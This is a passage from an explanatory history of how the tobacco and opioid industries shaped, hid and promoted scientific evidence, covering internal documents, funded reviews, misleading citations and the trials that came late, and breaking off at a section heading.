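Putting lawyers in charge also helped keep results secret, because courts generally protect communications between lawyers and their clients. Lawyers at Brown & Williamson screened scientific reports from affiliated companies so they could claim this protection. In 1986 one of them advised that the parent company, British American Tobacco, could keep useful information from people suing it only by hiring good lawyers and no longer producing such information abroad.

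### What company scientists wrote

The companies' internal papers, public since the 1990s, allow a comparison between what their scientists wrote and what the public heard.

| Years | Inside the companies | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–54 | Claude Teague, a Reynolds chemist, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer | The companies announced in the Frank Statement that there was no proof |
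| 1956–57 | Alan Rodgman, also at Reynolds, found compounds in Camel smoke from a family that includes carcinogens, and called for their removal | George Weissman of Philip Morris told a tobacco trade group that there was no conclusive evidence of a link with lung cancer |
| 1961–63 | A Liggett and Myers memo listed cancer-causing materials among the contents of cigarette tobacco | Reynolds wrote to a schoolteacher that medicine had found no direct causal link between smoking and any human disease |
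| 1978 | A Lorillard scientist wrote that the habit could never be safe | Philip Morris published a booklet stating that nobody had ever proved cigarettes unsafe |

The two columns do not flatly contradict each other in every row. Teague himself called the animal tests inconclusive. The public statements were mostly about proof, so an executive could make them while privately thinking that cigarettes probably caused cancer.

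The promise to share results is harder to excuse. In 1962 Rodgman wrote that Reynolds had left much of its data on smoke unpublished because it concerned substances that cause or promote cancer, or material the company might patent. He also described the evidence against cigarettes as "overwhelming" and the evidence for them as "scant". Management could hardly have overlooked Teague and Rodgman, since each later directed research at Reynolds.

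### The profession agrees and the public lags

Scientists reached agreement despite this strategy. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist toured the United States and Canada to talk to leading researchers inside and outside the industry, and reported that all but one of the people he met believed smoking caused lung cancer. The Royal College of Physicians of London published its report on smoking and health in 1962. In 1964 a report by an expert committee appointed by the US Surgeon General concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men. According to *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising in West Germany, these two reports generally established the risks of smoking internationally.

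The medical profession concluded that smoking was harmful because the tobacco companies did not control research funding or access to patients. The British government's Medical Research Council called a conference on lung cancer in 1947 and supported research afterwards. American scientists could also draw on public funds, and in the 1960s the long-running Framingham Heart Study found that smoking raised the risk of heart disease as well. The industry's grants were large enough to make news, but scientists could find other money to study smoking, whereas lead researchers had no comparable choice before the 1960s.

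Public opinion moved more slowly. In January 1954, the month of the Frank Statement, 41 per cent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. By September 1999 the figure was 92 per cent. In a 1970 survey for Reynolds, 68 per cent of smokers agreed that moderate smoking was safe or said they did not know. A psychologist told a federal agency in 1977 that almost half of smokers had not fully accepted that smoking was dangerous.

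These polls cannot show how much of the delay the companies caused, because smokers had their own reasons to doubt bad news about a habit they enjoyed and often could not break. But the industry thought its efforts had helped. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of its trade body, the Tobacco Institute, described its strategy of nearly 20 years as partly "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He judged that the strategy had worked in the courts and in politics but was failing with the public, because the industry had not given people a believable alternative explanation. He suggested two possible explanations, that smokers might differ from other people by constitution or that the diseases might have many causes.

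Regulation also came slowly. Congress required a warning on cigarette packs in 1965, but the FDA did not claim authority over tobacco until 1996, and the companies fought the claim in court. When sick smokers sued, the companies argued that people had always known the risks, although in the same decades the companies were telling schools and newspapers that nobody had established them.

After 1964 the companies could also reassure people with a new product. Government scientists hoped to develop a less dangerous cigarette, and the National Cancer Institute invited company representatives to help plan the work because they knew the product and would have to manufacture it. Manufacturers put tiny ventilation holes in the filters, so smoking machines drew in air along with the smoke and recorded less tar and nicotine. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, or puffed harder, and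 got the nicotine they wanted. Many took the low readings as a sign of safety, but *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) explains that these cigarettes brought no benefit to public health.

### Second-hand smoke

By the 1970s researchers had begun to publish evidence that smoke harmed non-smokers. This threatened sales more directly, because smokers can accept a risk to themselves but have a weaker claim to impose it on colleagues. In 1978 a polling firm advised the Tobacco Institute that the long-run antidote was to develop and publicise credible medical evidence that passive smoking was harmless.

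The evidence on passive smoking was also easier to attack because the increase in risk was much smaller. Active smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times, but in a large European study published in 1998, the International Agency for Research on Cancer found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk by about 16 per cent, and working among smokers by about 17 per cent. Small errors in a study can produce differences of that size. For example, some people who claim never to have smoked are smokers or former smokers, and they are more likely than others to be married to one. The companies cited this problem, known as misclassification bias, to challenge Takeshi Hirayama's influential 1981 study linking passive smoking to lung cancer.

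The objection was reasonable, but the companies tested it unfairly. They paid for a Japanese study of misclassification, and the law firm Covington & Burling managed it. An industry consultant published the results in 1995 as sole author, acknowledging the tobacco companies' financial support but not their lawyers' role. Ten years later E. Yano, one of the Japanese investigators, reported that the consultant had left out data that did not support misclassification bias, and that using all the data changed the conclusion.

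In 1988 three tobacco companies set up the Center for Indoor Air Research. Between 1989 and 1993 it gave $11.2 million to projects that scientific advisers had reviewed, and 70 per cent of them concerned indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Its board of tobacco executives chose another $4 million of projects itself, and almost two-thirds of those dealt with second-hand smoke. Most of the second-hand smoke projects measured how much smoke people breathed, not whether it made them ill. Witnesses had cited one study funded by the center to argue that good ventilation made smoking bans unnecessary, but congressional investigators found altered and fabricated data in it.

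The companies also tried to slow down regulators and raise the standard of proof. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that Philip Morris delayed the EPA's assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992. The agency classed second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen. Some of the industry's criticisms were valid, and the agency improved its report in response. A court still ruled against the assessment on procedural grounds in 1998.

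In Europe, Philip Morris lobbied for rules under which officials would disregard any study that found less than a doubling of risk. The rules would have excluded a 16 per cent increase, however well researchers had measured it. Yet if a disease normally strikes 1 in 1,000 people, exposing 10 million people to something that raises the risk by 16 per cent would cause 1,600 extra cases.

Some scientists outside the companies also thought the evidence on passive smoking was weak. In Quillette's *Dogmatism Data and Public Health* (2023), a researcher recalls asking patients about smoke at home, even whether a spouse smoked in the bedroom, and finding no clear link with lung cancer. He had few cases and drew no conclusions, but he later came to think that others were treating poor studies as additional proof. Such doubts are reasonable when an effect is small, and a sponsor can publicize them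 without having paid for them. Of 272 newspaper and magazine articles on passive smoking published between 1981 and 1994, 62 per cent concluded that the research was controversial.

### Barnes and Bero's study of review articles

Most officials and journalists read review articles, which summarise the research and draw a conclusion, rather than the original studies. Reviews of passive smoking disagreed, and Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) looked for the reasons in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*.

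The researchers collected 106 reviews and recorded whether each author concluded that passive smoking was harmful. They scored each review's quality and noted whether it was peer-reviewed, which diseases it covered, when it was published and whether its author had ties to the tobacco industry. They expected the reviews that found no harm to be lower in quality, less often peer-reviewed and more often written by people with industry ties. They then used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

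Only the industry tie made a clear difference, with an odds ratio of 88.4. The odds ratios for quality and for lack of peer review were 1.5 and 1.3, too close to 1 to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. The odds here are the number of reviews that found no harm for every one that found harm. If one in ten independent reviews found no harm, their odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 88.4 gives nearly 10 to 1, so about nine in ten industry-linked reviews would find no harm. That is about nine times the share of independent reviews, even though the odds ratio is 88.

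The estimate was imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 16.4 to 476.5. Even at 16.4, nearly two-thirds of the industry-linked reviews in this example would have found no harm.

The study cannot show that money changed anyone's mind. The companies may have hired people who already doubted the danger, a process Holman and Bruner call industrial selection. Either way, the effect on an official reading the reviews would be the same. Judging the reviews' quality would not have helped the official much, because lower quality scores did not explain the industry reviews' conclusions. Bero's own work was funded by the American Cancer Society and a California tobacco-disease programme, which also had a view about smoking. That funding may have influenced the study, but it is hard to see how it could have produced a gap this large.

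### The settlement and the Kessler ruling

In 1998 the attorneys general of 46 states settled their claims against the main cigarette companies in the Master Settlement Agreement, which dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. By 2000 Philip Morris had started its own external research programme with a similar structure. Three of its six advisers had been connected with the Center for Indoor Air Research, and an anonymous committee inside the company helped approve grants.

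The federal government had sued the companies separately in 1999, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them. She barred US tobacco companies from recreating the three bodies in form or function because the bodies had helped to defraud the public (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023, *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*). She did not bar the companies from doing or funding science.

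The companies had already changed their public position. In October 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website that there was an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases. Four months later it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the statement was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

### E-cigarettes and heated tobacco

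The industry now publishes more science than it did during the controversy. Braun and colleagues counted 8,077 journal articles with at least one author from a tobacco company. The annual number rose from 26 in 1973 to a peak of 575 in 2021. China's state tobacco company contributed to almost a third of the articles. Most of the work is in chemistry, toxicology and similar fields, while public health and cancer research each account for barely 1 per cent. That pattern may simply reflect what manufacturers need to know, since companies that grow and process a crop employ many chemists.

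Much recent interest concerns e-cigarettes, which heat a liquid containing nicotine, and devices that heat tobacco without burning it. Smokers who switch completely may well reduce their exposure to toxic smoke. But tobacco companies make most of the claims about heated tobacco and have run most of its trials, which independent reviewers have judged inadequate for predicting the effect on public health. In 2017 Philip Morris International set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World with nearly $1 billion. Matthes and colleagues call the foundation a front group, and other researchers have strongly disputed its claim to be independent.

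For *A conflict of interest is strongly associated with tobacco industry-favourable results* (2019), Charlotta Pisinger, Nina Godtfredsen and Anne Mette Bender analysed 94 publications without knowing who had funded them. According to *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023), their main result was that 95.1 per cent of studies with no financial conflict of interest found potential harm from e-cigarettes, compared with 7.7 per cent of those funded by the tobacco industry.

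The odds ratio for finding no harm was 91.5, this time for papers with strong or moderate conflicts of interest compared to the rest. In 2024 the National Committee Against Smoking, a French campaign group, reported this as "91.5 times more likely", the misreading described above. By the percentages, industry-funded studies found no harm about 19 times as often as independent ones. The confidence interval, from 10.9 to 771.4, was even wider than Barnes and Bero's, probably because few papers had industry funding. One more or one fewer favourable study could have changed the 7.7 per cent considerably.

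The researchers' category of "potential harm" is also a problem because it is so broad. A vapour can damage cells in a dish and still be much less dangerous than cigarette smoke. An independent toxicologist may test for any harm at all, while a company scientist may test whether the product is safer than smoking. Both could report honestly and be counted on opposite sides. Funding would then influence the literature through the choice of question, as it did under Little, and the count would not show which side is right about the risk to a smoker who switches.

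### Whether anyone should take the money

Since the 1990s, more institutions have decided not to accept tobacco-funded research or tobacco money. The American Thoracic Society's journals have refused tobacco-funded research since 1995, *PLOS Medicine* since 2010 and the *BMJ* since 2013, according to Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence*. Cancer Research UK and the Wellcome Trust, two large British research funders, have policies to keep the work they support away from tobacco interests. Several universities also refuse tobacco money.

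The case for refusing tobacco money rests partly on the companies' record and partly on how sponsorship affects sincere researchers. The paper *Conflicts of interest in e-cigarette research* (2019) argues that conflicts of interest create a bias researchers often do not intend. Funding can also buy a company respectability, even when a scrupulous scientist reports unwelcome findings. One of Philip Morris's criteria for choosing which applications to support was whether the research would enhance the company's credibility.

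Gannon and colleagues acknowledge that some people in public health nevertheless think regulation will achieve nothing unless the companies take part. Refusing to engage with the industry also has a drawback when it means refusing to answer arguments. In 2022 three consultants who had received money from a subsidiary of British American Tobacco criticised a review by Banks, Harris and colleagues (2022). They disagreed with the reviewers, who denied that the smokers who remain as smoking declines are the most heavily addicted. In their reply, *Tobacco Control Continues to Work as Smoking Prevalence Declines*, the reviewers declined to answer the specific points because their group does not engage with people the industry funds. They also asked the journal to stop printing such letters.

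Their reason was that companies cite critical letters as evidence against a paper, however its authors reply. Companies do this, and a journal has no duty to help them. But readers could not learn from the reply whether the consultants had found a mistake. Kehoe's advice to publish Patterson's work served science better than a refusal would have.

Regulators cannot refuse all company science, because they need to know what is in the products. In 1999 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, how to assess supposedly safer tobacco products. The institute invited the companies to submit evidence, and their lawyers vetted what they sent. Tan and colleagues could not tell whether these submissions changed the resulting report, but found that the companies were pleased with it. The institute recommended that manufacturers bear the burden of proof for claims of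 reduced risk and that independent experts judge the evidence. Under such a rule the companies still pay for most of the tests, and officials still have to deal with them. Between 2012 and 2021 staff of British American Tobacco or Philip Morris International attended 213 scientific events that the industry had not organised, including six that the FDA had organised.

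## 1980 to the present: the claim that opioid addiction was rare

For most of the twentieth century American doctors prescribed opioids sparingly because they feared addicting their patients. This left many people in pain, and the specialists who wanted doctors to prescribe more were responding to that problem. In 1986 the World Health Organization concluded that drugs could relieve cancer pain in most patients and encouraged doctors to use opioids. Later surveys suggested that as many as 40 per cent of cancer patients still did not receive opioids as accepted guidelines recommended.

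Many more people had long-term pain from other causes, such as arthritis and back injuries. Treating them could mean giving them opioids for years, so doctors needed to know how many would become addicted. From the 1980s on, specialists and drug companies told doctors that very few would, relying largely on two short publications.

### The letter of 1980

Hershel Jick and his assistant Jane Porter worked at the Boston Collaborative Drug Surveillance Program, which monitored the drugs that hospital patients received. In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed their letter "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated With Narcotics", a single paragraph of about a hundred words.

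Porter and Jick searched their files on 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction and considered only one of them major. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reproduces most of their text, including the conclusion that addiction was rare "in medical patients with no history of addiction".

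Four cases in 11,882 patients is about one in 3,000. That may well be an accurate count of the cases in the files, but doctors could not use it to predict what would happen to someone who took opioids at home for a year. A patient who received a single dose counted as much as one who received dozens. Porter and Jick did not report how much anyone took, for how long, or whether anyone checked on the patients after they went home. Addiction that began in hospital might only have become obvious later, when the patient tried to get more of the drug.

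Jick made the same point in 2017, when he told the Associated Press that the letter concerned people who received opioids in hospital for a short time and had no bearing on long-term use by outpatients, as CBS News reported. He said he was "essentially mortified" that drug companies had used it to sell their products. He also said on the radio programme *Morning Edition* that he and his colleagues had published nearly 400 papers on drug safety and that none had ever got into such a "bizarre and unhealthy situation" (NPR Illinois, 2017).

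Researchers at the University of Toronto, including Pamela Leung and David Juurlink, found 608 articles that cited Porter and Jick's letter between 1980 and March 2017. Eleven other letters that the journal printed at about the same time had a median of 11 citations, according to Consumerist's *These 101 Words May Have Pushed Opioids Into Dangerous Popularity* (2017). Citations of Porter and Jick more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin went on sale.

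The Toronto team also found that 439 articles (72.2 per cent) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and that 491 (80.8 per cent) did not mention that the patients had been in hospital, according to the Daily Beast. Few readers would have looked up a letter from 1980 to check. Rutgers notes that *TIME* magazine called the letter a "landmark study" in 2001. In its coverage of these errors, CBS News described all of the nearly 40,000 patients as people given powerful pain drugs, although about 28,000 of them had received none.

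Juurlink thinks it would be hard to overstate the letter's role in persuading ordinary doctors. His study shows that authors repeated the claim without its limits, but citation counts cannot measure how many prescriptions resulted. The one-paragraph letter would probably have changed little if nobody had promoted it. In 2017, 37 years after printing the letter, the journal added a warning that authors had "heavily and uncritically cited" it.

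### The 38 patients

The second publication, *Chronic use of opioid analgesics in non-malignant pain* (1986), did concern long-term use. Russell Portenoy and Kathleen Foley looked back at 38 patients who had been taking opioids for pain not caused by cancer, half of them for at least four years. The authors reported that 24 patients had acceptable or full relief and 14 had inadequate relief. The treatment became hard to manage in only two patients, both of whom had abused drugs before. Few patients made substantial gains in work or social life that the authors could attribute to the drugs.

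Portenoy and Foley concluded that long-term opioids could be a safe and more humane alternative to surgery or no treatment for patients with intractable pain and no history of drug abuse. The claim was modest, but the evidence was too weak to support much more. The study had no control group and included only patients who were still taking opioids, so it probably left out people who had stopped because of problems. Most doses were also low, and two-thirds of the patients took the equivalent of less than 20 milligrams of morphine a day.

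The study also had too few patients to show that addiction was rare. Even if none of the other 36 had any problem, the true rate of addiction could still have been 8 per cent, because at that rate a group of 36 would contain no cases about one time in 20. If millions of people took the drugs, a rate of 8 per cent would mean hundreds of thousands becoming addicted.

Other authors have cited the paper more than 500 times, and *Shifting interpretations in evidence and guidance in pain and opioids research* (2022) notes that critics blame it for "opening the floodgates" of opioid prescribing. In a later review, *Opioid therapy for chronic nonmalignant pain*, Portenoy called the published literature "very limited" but thought that growing clinical experience pointed to a group of patients who could do well on opioids. Clinical experience is a poor guide to addiction, however, because patients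 who become addicted have reason to hide it from the doctor prescribing the drug.

### OxyContin and its label

Purdue Pharma sold MS Contin, a slow-release morphine pill whose patents were due to expire. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, a study of the company's internal documents, explains that the coming expiry prompted Purdue to develop a successor, OxyContin. It contained oxycodone, an opioid that doctors already prescribed in pills such as Percocet. OxyContin released the drug over 12 hours, so each tablet could hold much more of it than those pills.

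The FDA approved OxyContin in 1995 for moderate-to-severe pain lasting more than a few days. The approved label included a statement that the slow release was believed to reduce the potential for abuse. According to *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a report by the GAO, the investigative office that works for Congress, FDA officials reasoned that people who abuse opioids want a rapid effect and would find a slow-release tablet less appealing.

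This was plausible for a tablet swallowed whole, but crushing it could release 12 hours' worth of the drug at once. The label warned patients against this because the dose might be toxic. According to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*, it was already known in 1996 that crushing released 68 per cent of the oxycodone. The FDA did not realise that people could also dissolve the tablets in water and inject them. The GAO thought the safety warning might have taught some people how to misuse the drug.

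*When Public Health Goes Wrong* points out that there was no evidence that OxyContin was less open to misuse than other oxycodone products. The label reported only a belief that it was, but sales staff could now cite a government-approved document to support it. The FDA removed the statement in 2001 and added its strongest warning. By the time of a later version of the label, doctors had been prescribing OxyContin for chronic pain for years. That version stated that addiction was reportedly rare in properly managed patients, but the next sentence stated that no data existed to establish the true rate in patients with chronic pain.

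### How Purdue sold the claim

Purdue wanted family doctors as well as cancer specialists to prescribe OxyContin. It expanded its sales force from 318 to 671 representatives and their list of target doctors from 33,000 to 94,000. The representatives earned an average salary of $55,000 plus annual bonuses of $15,000 to $240,000, according to *Harmful Marketing*. They told doctors that OxyContin was the drug "to start with and to stay with".

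Between 1997 and 2002, annual OxyContin prescriptions rose from about 250,000 to just over 1 million for cancer pain and from about 670,000 to 6.2 million for other pain. By 2003, nearly half of the doctors prescribing it worked in primary care, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) worried that many had too little training in treating pain.

Purdue's sales staff had a prepared answer for doctors who raised the risk of addiction. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* (Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a template letter that Purdue sent its representatives in 1998. The letter cited Porter and Jick and misdescribed how long their patients had taken the drugs. According to CASW Showcase's *What Happened to the Poster Children of OxyContin*, Purdue also sent 15,000 doctors a video of pain patients, claiming among other things that its drug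 was less addictive than others.

The FDA had little chance to stop such claims in advance. Companies had to submit promotional material when they first used it, but generally did not need approval. The agency received about 34,000 items in 2001, and in 2002 it had 39 staff positions for overseeing the advertising of every prescription drug. Purdue began distributing one promotional video in 1998 but failed to submit it for about three years. FDA officials who reviewed a similar video in 2002 thought it made unsubstantiated claims and played down the risks.

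Gupta and colleagues looked beyond Purdue and identified five inaccurate claims that the industry used to promote opioids: that opioids worked for chronic pain, that they were rarely addictive, that apparent addiction could be "pseudoaddiction", that no dose was too high, and that questionnaires could identify the patients at risk. They also identified 15 scientific articles that supported these claims. They then searched an archive of documents released through lawsuits and found 3,666 that cited the articles.

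The articles were cited most often in other academic articles, followed by materials such as courses and guidelines. Companies also cited some of them in applications to the FDA, listing Porter and Jick among the references without discussing the letter. Organisations with no evident stake in sales then repeated the claims. This made the consensus look broader than the research behind it, since a doctor who saw the same statement in a textbook, a course and a guideline might not have known that all three relied on the same few papers.

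The study has limits. The researchers chose the claims and the articles themselves, and the archive did not yet include the documents from Purdue's bankruptcy settlement. Their evidence covers how the industry presented the science, but they did not measure whether doctors who saw the citations prescribed more.

### The doctors whom the companies paid

Drug companies use the term "key opinion leader" for a respected doctor whom they pay to speak, write or advise. *Pharmaceutical industry use of key opinion leaders to market prescription opioids* (Gac, Tavares and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 503 company documents made public by a lawsuit in Oklahoma and based its account on the 15 that described the practice most fully.

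Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company that sold the fentanyl patch Duragesic, sorted opinion leaders into "Advocates", "Neutrals" and "Opponents". An employee explained in a 2002 email that opponents might "get hysterical" about abuse, and that a neutral doctor might be a good friend of Janssen who never mentioned the patch. In 2004 the company asked 1,000 doctors whose views influenced their prescribing, and collected 886 names. Cephalon, which sold a fentanyl lozenge, sorted its contacts into "good eggs" and "bad eggs".

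In November 2001 Janssen asked its scientific advisory board whether it should discuss the potential for abuse of Duragesic. The recorded answer was "'NO' – resounding and unanimous", because the advisers thought the discussion would be bad for the class of drugs and for patients and prescribers. They may have sincerely feared that frightened doctors would abandon patients in pain, since news reports about OxyContin had already made some doctors more cautious. But other doctors relied on these experts to explain the danger.

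In 2013 Lynn Webster was both president of the American Academy of Pain Medicine and a key opinion leader for the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. He had helped devise a questionnaire for predicting opioid abuse, and as president he wrote guidelines that recommended such questionnaires, which later studies found were of limited use. David Fishbain had worked as an expert witness for Purdue, but the disclosures in his 2008 article playing down addiction did not mention it.

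Professional societies also changed what doctors had to do. In 1995 the American Pain Society recommended that doctors treat pain as the "fifth vital sign" and check it as routinely as a patient's pulse. From 2001, hospitals had to meet pain standards to keep their accreditation. State medical boards relaxed their rules on opioids for chronic pain after professional societies lobbied them. Purdue paid for American Medical Association training on pain in 2007. *Pills and the damage done* describes free seminars where specialists and patient charities urged doctors to overcome their "opiophobia".

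Companies could also gain by industrial selection, choosing doctors who already believed that their colleagues withheld opioids too often and giving those doctors audiences, research money and slides. Portenoy published his 38 cases before OxyContin existed, though drug companies funded much of his research in the 1980s and 1990s.

### Mallinckrodt's 876 contracts

Mallinckrodt was much less famous than Purdue but sold nearly 40 per cent of the prescription opioids in the United States. In *Promoting opioids, a story about how to influence medical science and opinions*, Bernisson and Sismondo (2024) searched 1.4 million of the company's records and found 876 contracts for producing or spreading medical science. Most dated from 2011 to 2014, and many other contracts were missing from the archive.

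| Type of contract | Number | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of work | 309 | Services from communication agencies and firms that ran trials |
| Consulting agreement | 245 | Individuals hired for advisory boards, talks and discussions |
| Grant | 170 | Money for non-profits, hospitals, professional societies and courses |
| Author agreement | 69 | Terms between an agency and the person named as author |
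| Other | 83 | Payment records, proposals, study agreements and general contracts |

In a 2013 contract, for example, Mallinckrodt hired the agency Synchrony to produce six conference abstracts on a forthcoming opioid. Synchrony would find the references, write the text and manage the reviews. Five of the abstracts already had titles, but none had an author. Researchers found nearly 200 documents for a single journal article, including more than a hundred drafts.

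Talks were as tightly controlled. In 2011 Mallinckrodt agreed to pay another agency $677,110, or about $3,900 per event, for 175 events over three months at which doctors would speak to other doctors about its drug Exalgo. Speakers could not change the slides, because the FDA treated the talks as promotion. A $2.5 million grant paid for courses the FDA had asked for on managing the risks of opioids. The manager's goals included improving patients' outcomes "through education on higher doses".

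In experiments, Mallinckrodt gave crushed tablets to recreational drug users, who liked its slow-release version less than the ordinary one. This was better evidence than Purdue had offered in 1995, but it measured only how much experienced users enjoyed a dose. Mallinckrodt had not shown how many pain patients would become addicted after months of taking the tablets as prescribed.

### Pseudoaddiction

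The industry's materials included the claim of pseudoaddiction, which let doctors interpret signs of addiction as signs that a patient needed more opioids. David Weissman and David Haddox introduced the term in 1989, in a report on one patient. Greene and Chambers (2015) retell the case in *Pseudoaddiction*. A 17-year-old with leukaemia was in hospital with pneumonia and chest pain, and his doctors allowed him 5 milligrams of morphine every four to six hours. After a few days he was asking for doses early, requesting particular drugs, moaning and crying.

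Weissman and Haddox argued that the teenager behaved like an addict because his doctors had given him too little pain relief. They may well have been right, since a very ill patient in pain between doses has reason to ask for the next one. They advised doctors to trust such patients and treat the pain properly. The idea became a problem when others applied it to outpatients with long-term pain, whose doctors could not watch them all day.

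Supporters of the concept of pseudoaddiction proposed that doctors should distinguish it from addiction by the patient's motive. Someone who sought drugs to relieve pain had pseudoaddiction, and someone who sought euphoria was addicted. A 2003 method used the same 12 diagnostic criteria for both conditions and separated them by whether the behaviour was linked to pain. But a patient can have both pain and an addiction, and opioid withdrawal is itself painful.

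The other suggested test was to prescribe more opioids and see whether the behaviour stopped. This could mistake addiction for untreated pain, because an addicted person who has enough of the drug also has less need to ask for it. Suppose that 100 patients keep asking for early refills, 70 because of untreated pain and 30 because they are addicted. Their doctor raises every dose, and 60 of the first group and 25 of the second stop asking. The doctor now counts 85 cases of pseudoaddiction, 25 of them wrongly.

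The other 15 patients should at least raise doubts. But a doctor who had also learned that no dose was too high could decide that they needed still more. Some supporters warned that pseudoaddiction might turn into true addiction unless doctors treated it vigorously with opioids. A patient who did become addicted could therefore look like proof that the dose had been too low, and hardly any outcome would have given a doctor a reason to stop.

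Greene and Chambers searched the medical literature in November 2013 and found 224 publications that used the term "pseudoaddiction". None had tested whether pseudoaddiction existed as a condition distinct from addiction. Only 18 made their own argument about the concept. Twelve of these supported it, four rejected it and two treated it as a social judgement. The remaining 206 publications accepted it. Four of the 12 supportive papers disclosed drug company funding, while none of the other six of the 18 did.

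Those numbers are too small to prove that funding shaped the conclusions, and the 1989 report listed no company support. The more serious problem is that 206 publications repeated an untested idea as established knowledge. In 2014, guidelines for treating homeless patients still included an instruction to rule out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing an opioid disorder, with a citation to the 1989 report on the teenager.

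### The trials that nobody had to run

To learn whether long-term opioids were worth the risk, researchers needed to randomly assign patients with chronic pain to opioids or another treatment, follow them for a year or more, and check carefully for addiction. For a long time almost nobody ran such trials. *Who Benefits from Chronic Opioid Therapy* describes a review of 41 randomised trials in which opioids often beat placebo, but they lasted only 5 to 16 weeks.

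Without such evidence, estimates of addiction varied widely. A Cochrane review covered 26 longer studies with 4,893 patients and found signs of addiction in 0.27 per cent of patients in the studies that reported on it. *"One Size Fits All" Doesn't Fit*, which defends access to opioids for patients who benefit, suggests that the rate might be 0.14 per cent if the studies that did not mention addiction had seen none. That assumption is generous, because researchers seldom find addiction if they do not look for it. Only one of the 26 studies was a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak.

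At the other extreme, a 2011 study found that about 35 per cent of patients on long-term opioids had met the criteria for an opioid disorder at some point in their lives. This included disorders that began before the treatment, so it did not measure a new patient's risk either. Another review put the range at 0 to 50 per cent. A doctor who had seen all of this could reasonably have called the risk unknown, but not negligible.

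Unlike Ethyl, Purdue needed FDA approval to sell its product. But the approved use was pain lasting more than a few days, so Purdue could support it with short trials and then promote the drug for pain lasting years. The FDA did not use abuse-monitoring plans in 1995, and they were still optional in 2003. The companies had little reason to pay for research that could hurt sales. In 2019 Portenoy said that company funding for research into the risk of addiction had been "very limited between the 1980s and 2000s". In practice the burden of proof fell on the critics, as it had with leaded gasoline.

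The public data were also poor. In 2003, GAO tried to find out whether abuse was worse where OxyContin was more available, but could not because the figures on abuse were not "reliable, comprehensive, or timely".

The missing kind of trial was published in 2018, more than 22 years after the FDA approved OxyContin, with funding from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In the SPACE trial, Erin Krebs and her colleagues randomly assigned 240 veterans with chronic back pain or arthritis of the hip or knee to opioids or to other painkillers, starting with drugs such as paracetamol and ibuprofen. After 12 months, pain interfered with daily life about equally in the two groups, with average scores of 3.4 out of 10 with opioids and 3.3 with the other drugs. Pain itself was slightly worse in the opioid group, at 4.0 against 3.5, and that group had about twice as many side effects.

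The patients knew which treatment they were taking, which may have affected their pain ratings, though those who expected more from opioids would probably have rated them too favorably. The trial excluded patients already on long-term opioids, so it cannot show that such patients should stop. It was also too small to measure the risk of addiction. But it did undermine the claimed benefit that was supposed to justify that risk, at least for these common conditions.

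### The deaths and what caused them

Reports of people crushing and injecting OxyContin began to reach the national press in 2000, first from rural areas in and around Appalachia. Deaths from prescription opioid overdoses rose from 4,030 in 1999 to 16,651 in 2010. By 2021 the total since 1999 had reached 280,000, according to federal figures Bernisson and Sismondo cite.

Many doctors believed the reassurance that addiction was rare. In the review *Safe use of opioids in chronic noncancer pain*, Dews (2004), a pain specialist at the Cleveland Clinic, attributed doctors' reluctance to prescribe opioids partly to "misconceptions or fears" about addiction, and also recommended careful screening. A doctor who followed this advice would have been trying to relieve suffering as the profession taught.

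It is harder to establish how much of the crisis was caused by marketing. KFF Health News' *Purdue Pharma Made Improper Claims Regarding Painkiller OxyContin, GAO Report Says* quotes a Purdue spokesman as saying there was no "clear indication" that the company's marketing had led to abuse. GAO could not determine whether it had, and noted that some of the affected areas already had a history of prescription drug abuse. Insurers also paid for opioids much more readily than for addiction treatment.

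Differences between states provide much better evidence than the national trend, which mixes every cause together. A few states required doctors to write opioid prescriptions on special triplicate forms so that officials could monitor them. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* draws on internal Purdue documents in which the company's research showed that the forms discouraged doctors from prescribing strong opioids. The economist Abby Alpert and her colleagues found that after OxyContin's launch, overdose deaths grew more slowly in these states than in the rest. They concluded that the drug's introduction and marketing had played a leading role in the rise in deaths. States with strict rules may have differed in other ways too.

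Later overdose deaths also had other causes. By 2013 illegally made fentanyl was adding substantially to the number of deaths. More than 100,000 Americans died of drug overdoses of all kinds in the year to April 2021. Charles, Abouhassan and colleagues (2022), in *Prescribing Narcotics for Pain*, point to more lethal drugs and the isolation of the pandemic. Some of those who died had started with prescription pills, and others had never taken any. The claim that addiction was rare was unsupported, however many of the deaths it contributed to.

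### The Purdue cases

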